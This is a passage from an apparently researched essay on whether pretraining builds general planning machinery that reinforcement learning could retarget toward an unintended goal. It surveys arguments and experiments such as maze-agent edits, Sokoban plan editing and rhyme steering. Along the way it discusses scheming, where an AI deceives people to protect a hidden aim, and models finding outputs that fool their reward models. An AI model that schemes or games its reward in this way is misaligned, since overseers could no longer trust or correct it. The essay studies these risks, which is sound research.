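Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, and replaces it with a story about Ev, who designs the human brain's learning method and innate drives 100,000 years ago and tests them in the Africa of the time. She wants humans to have high genetic fitness, so she gives them a taste for sugar and an aversion to pain. When she comes back today, she finds ice cream, video games and birth control. The drives still work as she built them, but humans have created choices she never considered. Developers who choose an AI's rewards carefully could be surprised in the same way if the AI can invent new technology.

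Neither evolution nor Ev's story is an example of redirected search. In both, each brain starts learning from scratch, with its drives already in place. A base model already has a planner when reinforcement learning begins, and the reward then changes the same weights. Even if Pope is entirely right, the argument about redirected search is barely weakened. But human history also provides no evidence for the argument's most distinctive step.

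The order of training also matters for an objection from Vivek Hebbar, who co-wrote the post on path dependence. As Soares reconstructs it in a follow-up post, if the developers can score outcomes correctly, every update should teach the AI a little about how to succeed and a little about what to aim for. Soares replies that many of an AI's gains in skill may come from outside training, as much of human skill comes from textbooks rather than genes. In redirected search, pretraining supplies much of the skill and reinforcement learning has to supply the aim, so much depends on how accurately the reward expresses what the developers want.

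### Can good aims carry over too?

Some researchers think that alignment should carry over to new domains better than ability does. Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, points out that judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. Developers often build the reward model, which scores a language model's answers, by adding a single small layer to a large network, which suggests that the network has already learned most of what it needs to judge them. Pretraining also supplies plenty of material on human values, because people often discuss them. And an AI that isn't sure whether something is good can assume it's bad and avoid it.

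These points show that a model can recognise good outcomes, which isn't the same as aiming for them. Soares wrote in 2022 that he expected language models to answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions, and that this would be little evidence either way. Millidge admits he doesn't fully understand how training instils values in an agent that partly plans and partly acts on habit. He also notes that an AI trained hard against a reward model may find outputs that fool the reward model.

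Still, the knowledge could affect which target the search is redirected toward. In an essay responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Joe Carlsmith argues that natural selection couldn't have aimed humans at genetic fitness, because until recently they had no concept of it. Language models learn early on what honesty and helpfulness are, so training can use these concepts when it forms the model's motives, and Carlsmith thinks this makes it more likely to do so. A planner can acquire "help the user" as a target if the network already has some representation of helping.

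*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* gives a reason to doubt that reward would select this target even if it is available. An AI that sincerely cared about people might tell raters things they don't want to hear, or spend time wondering whether solving millions of calculus problems is the best use of its effort. An AI with a slightly different aim would score higher, and would do so during training, before it had met any unfamiliar situation.

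Experiments on how aims carry over have given mixed results so far. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values, between pretraining and the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on the documents used earlier. What a model has already learned about itself can therefore influence which aim it learns from the same examples. But in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), similar training mainly affected results on tests close to the training material. On more realistic conversations and agent tasks, one model scored about the same whether it had been trained on documents about aligned or misaligned AIs.

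Carlsmith also thinks safety requires less than the book assumes. An AI that optimises the whole future would need almost exactly the right values, but an AI that follows instructions only needs to refuse harmful options in the situations it encounters. Similarly, an image classifier can be reliable enough to use even though some strange pictures fool it. He notes that people who treat current models' bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard should also count their good behaviour as evidence that it is easier. Even so, he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs whose motives people don't understand.

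Byrnes thinks the two sides disagree partly because they assume different amounts of supervision. If people stay involved at nearly every step, they can say what they think of each new option, and an AI that understands them can act on their views. If an AI learns by itself for a long time, it will find options that nobody has expressed an opinion about, and its motives will have to guide it well without correction. He doubts that people will stay involved, and leans toward pessimism. If reinforcement learning had redirected a planner toward a slightly wrong target, an agent that checked in with its users every few minutes might do little harm, while one that worked unsupervised for months could pursue that target in situations its training never covered.

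## Should we expect prediction to build general planning machinery?

A redirected agent needs a planner to pursue its target. Premise 1 is that pretraining builds one, and premise 2 is that later training can change the planner's target while leaving the rest mostly unchanged. Much of the theoretical debate about these premises took place in a few blog posts and their comments, starting in August 2022.

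### Why a predictor might learn to plan

The simplest reason to expect planning is that the training text is full of people who plan. But the incentive to learn planning may be small. If planning ahead raises the probability a model gives to the correct next word from one tenth to one half, the penalty on that word falls from about 2.3 to 0.7. If only one word in a thousand depends on anyone's plan, the average penalty falls by just 0.0016. A model would probably learn grammar and common facts long before it learned to plan, and it might never learn to plan if rules of thumb captured most of the gain. The incentive is stronger in records of games. *Searching for Search* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, suggests that a model would plausibly need to consider future moves to predict chess games.

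Hubinger and colleagues give another reason in *Risks from Learned Optimization*: a planner can be a compact substitute for a huge store of answers. Suppose a country has 1,000 junctions, each with four roads. Signs directing drivers to Seattle need 999 entries, one at each other junction. A planner needs a map of all 2,000 roads and a procedure for searching it, so the signs are more compact. But if drivers want to reach any junction, the signs need 999,000 entries, while the planner needs only the same map and procedure. Real signs could share entries, since routes to neighbouring towns mostly coincide, but the gap would still be large.

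In this example, the planner is more compact only because drivers have many destinations. A base model has to predict characters with many different aims, so it is closer to the country with 1,000 destinations. A network trained from scratch on one task is closer to the country where everyone drives to Seattle.

Wentworth explains that training might find the compact solution because it uses fewer weights and leaves more of them free to vary. More settings of the network therefore implement it, so training that starts from random weights is more likely to reach it. For example, in a tiny network with 100 weights, each either on or off, a solution that requires particular values for 30 weights leaves the other 70 free, so 2^70 settings implement it. A solution that requires particular values for 40 has only 2^60, about a thousandth as many.

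Wentworth argues that a planner which calls itself on smaller problems must accept different targets. This applies even if nobody ever asks for a final destination other than Seattle, a case where compactness alone might favour a planner that can only go there. The program could still fix Seattle as the final destination, but changing it would then mean changing one entry. *Searching for Search* adds that gradient descent may favour separate parts in general, because if every part of a network depends on every other part, most changes to the weights break something.

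A planner whose target has changed also needs rules of thumb that suit the new target. Wentworth expects most of the old ones to carry over, because every plan in a given environment faces the same constraints, such as time, money and the law, and the same few tend to be the tightest. The planner can generate new rules of thumb by solving an easier version of the problem first. It can also save solutions to problems that come up often, such as booking a flight and getting to the airport, which most long trips involve whatever the destination.

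Thane Ruthenis, commenting on Wentworth's post, added that agents keep facing new situations, where they can't have memorised the right response. If failure is fatal, this creates direct pressure toward general problem solving. Wentworth agreed that his post had missed this point. Language models also meet new text all the time, because developers mostly avoid repeating training examples. But a wrong prediction only slightly raises the model's penalty, and a rule of thumb that is roughly right in new situations may be enough to keep the penalty low.

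### What planning costs

The compression argument leaves out how long a program takes to run, as Ivan Vendrov pointed out in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). The usual measure of a program's simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that does the job. By this measure, the simplest way to sort a deck of cards is probably to shuffle it repeatedly until it is in order. For ten cards, that takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average.

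Vendrov thought people find search natural because human programmers prefer short programs, since their time costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent is limited instead by the size of the network, which developers choose in advance, and it adjusts the weights to perform as well as possible within that size. Vendrov imagined a network with at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Computation and memory used to compare options can't be used to produce a better answer directly. He therefore thought training might well produce a diffuse bundle of heuristics.

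He allowed that training might still build a search process in random mazes, where there are few shortcuts to learn. Training might also build systems that pursue goals without searching, as a thermostat does by comparing the current temperature with the desired one. This second possibility matters a lot for premise 2, because anyone can retarget a thermostat by turning its dial, even though it never compares plans.

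Part of the disagreement was about what counts as search. Vendrov counted a process as search if it evaluates many candidates before returning the best one. He didn't think human problem solving was very search-like, since people might evaluate a few dozen possibilities at most. The argument about reinforcement learning needs only a planner in Wentworth's broader sense, so premise 1 could be true even if Vendrov is right about search in his own sense. Vendrov's point about the budget applies to both kinds, because general machinery in any form takes up room in the network.

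Within days, Vendrov partly changed his mind. In a comment on Wentworth's post, he said the post had made him substantially more inclined to expect something like the A* algorithm inside trained networks, despite the computation needed to run it. He thought the existence of general methods for generating rules of thumb was a strong argument for expecting this.

He did not accept that the recursion argument applies to transformers, the design behind most current language models. In one pass, information moves through a transformer's layers in a single direction, and no layer can call itself. As *Searching for Search* explains, a transformer that needs the same subroutine at five points in one pass has to learn five separate copies of it. So although recursion makes a written program shorter, it wouldn't save a transformer any weights.

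Written reasoning removes much of this obstacle, because the model reuses the same weights for every token. It can plan the drive to Sacramento in one paragraph and the drive from there to Seattle in the next. But pretraining gives it practice at this only where the text shows someone's reasoning. A novelist rarely writes down how she worked out the courier's route, so a base model without such examples has to work out the route within its forward passes or rely on what couriers in novels usually do.

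In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah argues from a similar limit on computation that most of a model's planning skill might lie in which plans it proposes. A model that can perform 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose the quality of proposed plans follows a bell curve and the model judges quality perfectly. The best of 100 plans is on average about 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.9 better. Comparing a hundred times as many plans therefore gains less than 1.5 standard deviations, and a model could gain as much by learning to propose somewhat better plans.

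Shah also asked why training would build a general planner if the system only ever had one goal. He thought gradient descent would more likely fill such a system with rules specific to that goal. He started out sceptical because the idea of a retargetable planner is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, and he found the arguments for it fairly weak.

His question applies less to a base model, which has no single goal that its rules could be specific to. But his point about proposals still applies, because a base model learns to propose plans from what people in its training text try to do. If reinforcement learning gave it an aim that people seldom have, its first proposals would probably be poor, even if it could judge them accurately. So repointing should work best for targets that resemble ordinary human aims.

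### Does training favour short descriptions?

Vendrov continued to reject the compression argument itself. He believed that gradient descent finds solutions with a low *norm*, meaning a small sum of squared weights, and that this differs from having a short description. Developers often add *weight decay*, which pushes weights toward zero during training. Suppose one solution uses a single weight of 10 and another uses a hundred weights of 0.5. The single weight is easier to describe, but weight decay would favour the hundred small weights, because their squares add up to 25 while the square of the single weight is 100.

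If a planner resembles the single large weight and a bundle of heuristics resembles the hundred small ones, weight decay works against premise 1. But in Vendrov's own example, a small network, weight decay slowly replaced memorised answers with a general algorithm, so a low norm can accompany generality in at least some cases.

Vendrov also argued that if training favoured short descriptions, developers should be able to compress a model such as GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size. In practice, he said, performance fell sharply once the model was compressed below about half its size. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a network with half its directions free to vary already has a great deal of freedom. That freedom may also lie in combinations of weights, so developers can't simply delete the spare ones. The figure of one half is weak evidence today, since much smaller models now outperform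 GPT-3.

Bushnaq suspected that low norm and short description were roughly equivalent, and he later tried to connect neural networks with *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised way of learning that considers every program that fits the data and treats shorter programs as exponentially more likely. *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* presents his basic idea that simpler hypotheses take up exponentially more of the space of possible network weights. In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) derived an upper limit on the errors of an idealised learner that uses neural networks, including its errors on data unlike its training data.

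An earlier sketch, *Proof idea* (2025), treats learning in recurrent networks, which can loop, as Solomonoff induction restricted to programs with limited length, running time and memory. If something like this is correct, both sides of the 2022 debate were partly right, because training would favour short programs, but only among those that fit Vendrov's budget.

A reply in the discussion of *My criticism of singular learning theory* points out that singular learning theory, on which Bushnaq builds, measures how hard it is to represent a pattern in the weights of a particular network. This is related to the length of the shortest program, but it isn't the same. For example, a loop that takes one line in an ordinary program may take many layers in a transformer. Ard Louis, a physicist at Oxford, accepts that deep networks must have some bias toward simplicity, but notes that there are many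 versions of Occam's razor. So the theory gives a reason to expect general methods over pure memorisation, but it doesn't settle whether a planner is simpler than a good set of heuristics when both have to fit in a transformer.

### A chess engine with a new goal

The strongest objection to premise 2 in the 2022 comments came from the person who brought up Stockfish. They thought that the best programs for a fixed computing budget can't be generally retargetable. To see how much strength a program would lose if its goal changed, suppose an engineer sets a chess engine to finish each game with as many of its own pawns as possible, while its opponent still plays to win.

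The Chess Programming Wiki lists the main parts of Stockfish's search, and a University of Vermont course page describes how engines evaluate positions and look up openings and endgames. The new goal affects these parts very differently.

| Part | What it does | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Board and rules | Tracks the pieces and lists legal moves | Works as before |
| Look-ahead | Explores moves and replies, going deeper each time | Mostly works |
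| Position memory | Saves the scores of positions it has examined | The method works, but the saved scores are wrong |
| Move ordering | Tries the most promising moves first | Has to gather new statistics during play |
| Evaluation | Estimates which side is winning | Often misleading |
| Opening book | Supplies moves from known games | Often misleading |
| Endgame tables | Give the exact result when few pieces remain | Useless until someone recomputes them |

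The old evaluation would do harm. A player starts with eight pawns and can never gain one. An engine built to win tries to promote its pawns to queens, and each promotion now loses it a pawn. It also protects its king, even though being checkmated early with all eight pawns still on the board would be a perfect result.

Even the look-ahead still reflects the old goal. Chess engines assume that whatever is good for one side is equally bad for the other. The retargeted engine would therefore model its opponent as hunting pawns and avoiding giving checkmate, when the opponent would gladly give checkmate. An engineer could replace the evaluation with a count of pawns, and the engine would then play quite sensibly, but it would detect threats only as far as it could look ahead.

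The commenter thought that specialised rules multiply a program's speed, so a general program would be hopelessly outmatched, like one that sorts a list by random shuffling when its competitor has a proper sorting algorithm. This seems too pessimistic given how well Fairy-Stockfish plays. Fairy-Stockfish is a version of the chess program Stockfish adapted for many variants of chess, and users can define a new variant by writing its rules in a file. According to its *Playing strength* page, it usually plays at master level in variants it has never encountered, without any adaptation.

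Specialised knowledge still adds a lot. Fairy-Stockfish is superhuman in all the major regional forms of chess when it uses neural networks trained to evaluate positions in particular variants. It generally doesn't outperform rival programs in games such as shogi, which have many highly specialised engines. Stockfish would probably cope less well with the pawn goal than Fairy-Stockfish's record suggests, because Fairy-Stockfish's developers designed it to be general, and a new variant may change how the pieces move while keeping checkmate as the aim.

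For premise 2, this suggests that a planner whose target changes could lose much of its strength and still be capable. In redirected search, training also continues after the change, so the model could learn the missing skills. A base model has had to plan for many different aims, which makes it more like Fairy-Stockfish than an engine with one goal, though its abilities are presumably uneven. The commenter pointed out that people are general problem solvers too, and are much better at seeking status than at making large cubes of iron. Another commenter replied that a retargeted system could pursue its new goal inefficiently but still well enough to matter. That is probably right unless the system has to compete with others that specialised in the same goal from the start.

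### Is the goal a separate part?

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the picture of a planner with a replaceable goal. Their main subject is *scheming*, in which an AI deceives people to protect a hidden aim, and they put the chance that it emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. *Goal realism* is their term for the view that an AI's goals are a basic part of what explains its behaviour. They favour *goal reductionism*, the view that the AI learns many rules of thumb for different contexts and people describe the resulting behaviour as the pursuit of a goal. Belrose later clarified that their case against scheming doesn't depend on this view.

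They also argue that keeping the goal separate is inefficient, because training a whole network for one task usually works better than building it from reusable modules. They quote Beren Millidge, who points out that a fully retargetable system has to keep information irrelevant to its current goal and give up shortcuts that work only for that goal. For example, a planner that only plans routes to Seattle doesn't need a map of Florida's roads.

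But a base model has to predict documents about many different trips, and the next one may be to Miami, so it can use information about roads that would be wasteful for a system with one goal. The objection becomes stronger once reinforcement learning begins. If developers reward one type of task for long enough, training may build shortcuts for that task and overwrite knowledge that no longer affects the score. A planner could therefore be retargetable when reinforcement learning starts and much less so by the end.

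Belrose and Pope also argue that an internal objective may have little to do with what a system does overall. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes several plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If the system evaluates only a few plans, the result depends mostly on what the language model tends to propose. If it evaluates an enormous number, it will find plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They see no reason to expect a plan to blackmail the hospital's administrator, because the classifier learned from ordinary medical plans and nothing in that training would lead it to give blackmail an extreme score.

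This is a good argument against assuming that any internal score works like a human desire. But in the hospital system, the objective only ranks finished plans and never affects how the language model produces them. In the planner Wentworth describes, the goal determines which smaller problems to solve and which options are worth exploring, so changing the goal would also change the proposals. Belrose and Pope answer that any such planner still uses an internal score to select among computations, so its behaviour would still depend on everything else that shapes those computations. That seems true, but a change of goal could still have a large effect.

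Belrose and Pope also use the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies. In a pond where nearly every small black dot is a fly, evolution can't select for frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at black dots. Fodor thought this was a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope instead conclude that the frog has no precise inner goal, and that training only has to produce good behaviour in the situations a system is likely to meet. But a redirected agent might meet unlikely situations. A frog in a pond full of black pellets would starve if it kept snapping at them, even if its goal was imprecise.

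Goal reductionism doesn't settle premise 2. A route planner consists entirely of simple operations, and someone could describe everything it does without mentioning a goal. But it still stores a destination, and changing that destination changes the route it recommends. Experiments that alter a trained network's internals could test whether it has anything similar.

### How clear is the idea of a target?

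Those experiments need some idea of what to look for, and *Searching for Search* is largely about how little idea researchers have. An image classifier narrows a vast range of possible pictures to a single label, layer by layer, but hardly anyone would call this search. People disagree about whether natural selection counts. The post suggests measuring how far a process narrows the options. Picking one plan out of 1,024 takes 10 bits of optimisation, since 1,024 is 2^10, and a researcher can then ask where in the network those bits come from.

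Many of them may come from how a planner represents the problem. Chess masters remember positions from real games much better than novices do, because they see familiar groups of pieces as single units. Their advantage disappears when the pieces are in random positions. A planner can also work with constraints instead of plans, for example by looking for the threats that any good move must deal with. It might not represent a complete plan until the end, so a researcher who looked only for a list of candidate plans would miss the planning.

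The target is just as hard to identify. In A*, it is a location on the map, and in many chess programs, it is a formula that scores positions. Nobody knows what form it would take in a planner that gradient descent had built, especially one that creates its own subgoals. It might be a single representation or be spread across the parts of the network that interpret the prompt, recall similar cases and judge progress. Premise 2 is much more plausible if the target is a single representation.

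### Planning as learned habit

All of these arguments assume that humans have general planning machinery, which a model would need to imitate. In the comments on his post, Vendrov doubted that search explains why humans are so much more capable than other animals. He thought a more plausible explanation was that language and imitation let people accumulate knowledge and coordinate on a huge scale. Another commenter replied that a bundle of heuristics couldn't build a steam engine without long trial and error, and that people built one without generations of selective breeding for engineering ability.

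A more radical view is that human long-term planning is mostly a collection of habits that people learn from one another. A student near the end of high school may start looking at colleges because everyone else is, or because it fits the kind of person she wants to be, even though an observer could describe this as planning for a career. Over thousands of years, people copied the habits of those who succeeded, so the habits that survived look as if they were designed to reach goals. If this is how people plan, a language model could predict them well by learning the same habits from text, without needing a general planner.

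Wentworth's main example is hard to explain in this way. A man he calls Benito had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, build a prototype of an office and ship books abroad in time for Christmas, among many other tasks. He did most of them only once, so he can't have had a ready-made habit for each, but he could have had a smaller set of very general habits, such as listing the constraints, asking someone who has done it before and starting with whatever takes longest. A model that learned these from text would be able to plan for a wide range of goals, which is most of what premise 1 requires. But each habit might take on whatever goal seemed appropriate in the situation, and there might be no single place where training could change them all.

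## Have researchers managed to redirect a trained network's goal?

Some trained networks look ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) describes tests on Leela, a chess program, in which researchers overwrote what the network had computed about individual squares. Overwriting the square where the player's following move would land damaged the network's choice of the current move far more than overwriting most other squares. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned priors can override the look-ahead. Networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban form routes many steps long. The evidence in language models is more limited. Hanna and Ameisen found planning over a word or two, and *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that larger models hold information about a coming rhyme at the end of the previous line.

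Premise 2 is the stronger claim that the same machinery would serve a different goal if training changed only a small part of the network. Researchers can test this by making a small change themselves and seeing what the network does. They can edit the weights, which stay the same from one input to the next, or the *activations*, which are the numbers the network computes for a particular input.

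### Moving the cheese inside a maze agent

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network with 3.5 million weights that other researchers had trained by rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right corner. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the two, a formula based on three distances predicted its choice 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. So the agent seems to have had at least two targets, and the layout of the maze helped determine which one it pursued.

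The network has 128 grids of activations about halfway through, each laid out like a small map of the maze. Mini and colleagues found that eleven of these grids had high values where the cheese was. In 200 mazes, they replaced the activations in those eleven grids with ones from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. When they raised just one of the 32,768 activations to a high value, the agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

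This worked only partially. The edits couldn't send the agent to arbitrary squares, and they became less effective the further the chosen square was from the route to the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues scored the edits by the average probability of each step along the direct path to the chosen square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, editing one activation scored 0.647 and editing all eleven grids scored 0.695. These scores are per step, so an agent with a probability of 0.647 at each step would complete a ten-step path without deviating only about 1.3% of the time. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also have tracked the cheese.

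Mini and colleagues conclude that the network's goal representations are redundant, distributed and retargetable. But the edit may have changed where the agent located the cheese rather than what it was looking for. If someone moved Seattle on a route planner's map, the planner would send drivers to the wrong place, but its destination would still be Seattle. Another of their experiments supports this reading. Subtracting the activations associated with the cheese made the agent less likely to go to it, and often had the same effect as stopping the network from perceiving the cheese. Adding those activations didn't make the agent more likely to go to the cheese.

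### A longer route to the same goal

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four marked squares, and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned the game from reward alone. The researchers used *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's activations. For each square, the probes predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed routes from the boxes to the marked squares. The routes improved when the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, which gave the network more time to compute.

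*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how a network of this kind builds its routes. The network extends them forward from the boxes and backward from the marked squares. When a route runs into an obstacle, the network erases the last few steps, which lets it switch to another route. This is much closer to planning a route than to following fixed directions.

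Bush and colleagues then edited the plan. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent would normally take, and a long one. They changed the activations to mark the short route's squares as ones the agent would never use, and to point it toward the start of the long route. They tried this on 200 levels where the agent itself had to walk further and 200 where it had to push a box further. Depending on which layer they edited, the agent walked the long way in 90–99% of cases and pushed the box the long way in 56–81%. Random edits of similar size had the same effect in 28–34% and 4–32% of cases, respectively.

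The agent's goal stayed the same throughout. An intervention counted as successful only if the agent still solved the level, with every box on a marked square. The edit blocked one route in the agent's plan, and the agent found another way to reach the same goal. That is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build a planner in a small network, but it doesn't show that anyone can give the planner a new goal. To show that, an edit would have to make the agent pursue a different goal, such as gathering the boxes in a corner, and plan for it about as well as before.

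### Transplanting an objective

*Searching for Goals* describes a more direct attempt to test Wentworth's proposal to retarget a search. The researchers used Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, because it offers many goals, including hunting, mining and making tools. Sokoban offers only one, and the post calls retargeting infeasible there. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights, trained with reinforcement learning for a billion steps.

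The researchers first used probes to look for the agent's current goal in its activations. These probes predicted likely goals accurately, but so did probes given only the game's input to the agent. If a player needs food and is standing beside a cow, the next goal is easy to guess from the game alone. The probes therefore found no extra information about goals in the activations. The researchers also tried using the probes' results to steer the agent toward other goals, but this didn't work.

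Editing the weights was more successful. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the agent for 50 million steps on new rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows. They then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting 500 to 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original to match the fine-tuned copy on the new objective.

This result supports premise 2 less than it first appears to, because the fine-tuning heavily penalised changes to the weights and so encouraged small ones. The researchers also doubt that they redirected any long-term planning. They conclude that the agent had "goal-conditioned reflexes", at least some of which were retargetable, but no retargetable long-horizon reasoning. Training it to hunt cows may only have strengthened its existing rules for hunting cows. The weights that mattered seemed to be tied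 to particular goals, and the researchers found no common set that they could redirect to any goal.

So even a bundle of heuristics can acquire a new objective through a tiny change, if it already has rules for that objective. Counting the weights that reinforcement learning changes in a language model is therefore not enough to establish premise 2. The researchers suggest that their agent's narrow range of goals may matter less for language models, which could have learned goals about almost anything from text.

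### What remains of the old goal

In the argument about redirected search, reward changes the search's target without an engineer choosing which weights to edit. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines what happens when a second reward follows a first. Brown and Young trained small networks to find an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze, then retrained copies on a different object. This produced 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two.

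Brown and Young tested each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that the agents had never seen in training. A single score for each object, like a chess rating, predicted which object an agent preferred in about 90% of the held-out pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even though they had never had to choose between two such objects in training.

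Retrained agents typically kept part of their old goal. An agent that learned to find red crosses and then black diamonds would typically still place some value on red things and crosses. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about what was new in the second object. For example, an agent retrained from red crosses to black crosses could keep going for crosses and learn little about black. Reversing the order of the two stages sometimes changed the final preferences considerably.

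Later training seems to have added to and adjusted the things the agents valued, some of which survived from earlier training, rather than replacing a single goal. If language models behave similarly, reinforcement learning might leave a model with a mixture of its new goal and the ones it used to plan for. The comparison is loose, though, because the agents' first stage of training also used reward, not prediction. Brown and Young measured what the agents valued but didn't test whether they planned.

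### Models built with a place for the goal

Separating a goal from the skill needed to reach it is much easier if the designers do it in advance. *Preference Goal Tuning* (Zhao, Lian and colleagues, 2024) used two Minecraft agents, GROOT and STEVE-1, that take a goal as a separate input. The goal is a list of numbers that the agent normally derives from a prompt, such as a text instruction or a video. Zhao and colleagues trained only those numbers and left all the agents' weights unchanged.

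The researchers started with an ordinary prompt and let the agent attempt the task, typically about a hundred times. They then picked out the best and worst attempts and adjusted the goal to make the actions in the good ones more likely and those in the bad ones less likely. Across 17 tasks, performance improved by an average of 72.0% for GROOT and 81.6% for STEVE-1. Some of these gains are large only because the starting point was low, as when one of GROOT's success rates rose from 1.2% to 7.4%, an improvement of more than 500%. On two tasks where STEVE-1 had never succeeded, tuning the goal made no difference because there were no good attempts to learn from.

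Zhao and colleagues' study, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, compared tuning only the goal with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. Full fine-tuning did better on some tasks in familiar surroundings, but tuning only the goal did 13.4% better when the starting conditions and surroundings changed. If full fine-tuning had changed only the goal, the two methods should have done about equally well in the new conditions. It probably also taught the agent details of its training surroundings. The study therefore shows that changing only the goal can work well, but it doesn't show that gradient descent changes only the goal when it is free to change every weight.

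It is also weak evidence about language models. GROOT and STEVE-1 have a separate input for the goal and were trained with many different goals. That training directly rewards the separation that premise 2 requires. An agent that ignored the goal input would often do the wrong thing, and one that learned a separate set of skills for each goal would waste much of its capacity. A base model has no input reserved for goals. It has to infer what a character wants from the text, and training rewards it only for predicting the next token, whether or not it represents the goal separately.

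### Steering a network trained only to predict

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues studied a case closer to that of a base model. They trained networks from scratch to predict the behaviour of agents that visited coloured locations in a certain order. Some agents moved around a simple grid, and others were simulated four-legged robots that had to control each joint. The training data included what the agents observed and did, but not their rewards or goals.

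The networks learned to represent the goals anyway. In the grid world, a linear probe could identify the location an agent was heading for, and its confidence increased as the agent moved. Kobayashi and colleagues then used labelled recordings to train a small controller for each location, keeping the network's own weights fixed. Each controller multiplies the activations at one layer by a learned matrix and adds the result back to them. Controllers placed about halfway through the network worked best. By switching them on in the right order, the researchers got the network to visit locations in new orders and in longer sequences than any in its training.

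This is the best evidence for premise 2 among these experiments. The network used the same walking and steering skills to reach whichever location a small added part selected, even though nobody had designed it to accept a goal. The researchers also trained a second network, without labels, to choose the controllers, then improved its choices with reinforcement learning. The resulting system solved tasks that gave a reward only for completing the whole sequence.

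Ordinary reinforcement learning failed on the same tasks. The pretrained network completed a sequence by chance only about once in a million attempts, so it almost never received a reward to learn from. This failure is weak evidence about easier tasks, where a model succeeds often enough to learn. The researchers avoided the problem by pretraining the predictor and then keeping it frozen. When they instead trained a predictor from scratch together with the second network, the neat division into goals mostly failed to appear, and reinforcement learning almost never succeeded. The division therefore seems to depend on a first stage of training on prediction alone. But because the predictor stayed frozen after that stage, the experiment doesn't show whether the division would survive reinforcement learning that changed the predictor's weights.

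In these recordings, the agents were always heading for one of a few coloured locations, so the next location was one of the most useful hidden facts for a network to infer. Text is also much more varied, and a character's goal is only one of many hidden facts in it, along with the topic and the writer's style. And a controller that selects one of a few familiar goals doesn't show that a network can plan for an unfamiliar one.

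### Changing a rhyme

The clearest changes of target in language models involve much smaller goals. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open language models, including base models, on rhyming couplets. To redirect a rhyme from "sick" to "pain", they took the average activations at the end of lines rhyming with "pain" and subtracted those for lines rhyming with "sick". They then added this difference to the activations at one token near the end of the couplet's first line. In most models, the second line ended with the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed.

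The change also affected the words leading up to the rhyme. In one example, Google's Gemma2 9B ended a line about soaring with "true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it toward words like "light", it wrote "bathed in a golden light". To check that the whole line suited the new rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word, then asked the model to complete the line. It chose the new rhyme about as often as it chose the original rhyme in unsteered lines. Hanna and Ameisen ran a similar test on Qwen-3 models and found little sign that the earlier words suited the new rhyme better, so it is still unclear how far the planning extends.

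In this small domain, a small change does redirect the same machinery to a new target, but the machinery seems to be specific to the task. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, accounted for most of the steering's effect on rhymes but contributed little when the model planned the answer to a question. Hanna and Ameisen also found different mechanisms for different tasks, and describe the result as "piecemeal planning abilities". They suggest that pretraining may do little to encourage planning, because it always supplies the correct next word, even if the model failed to prepare for it. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes.

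### Goals inside a language model agent

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for larger goals in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They gave it a maze written as text and asked it to reach a marked square, one move at a time. They then trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations.

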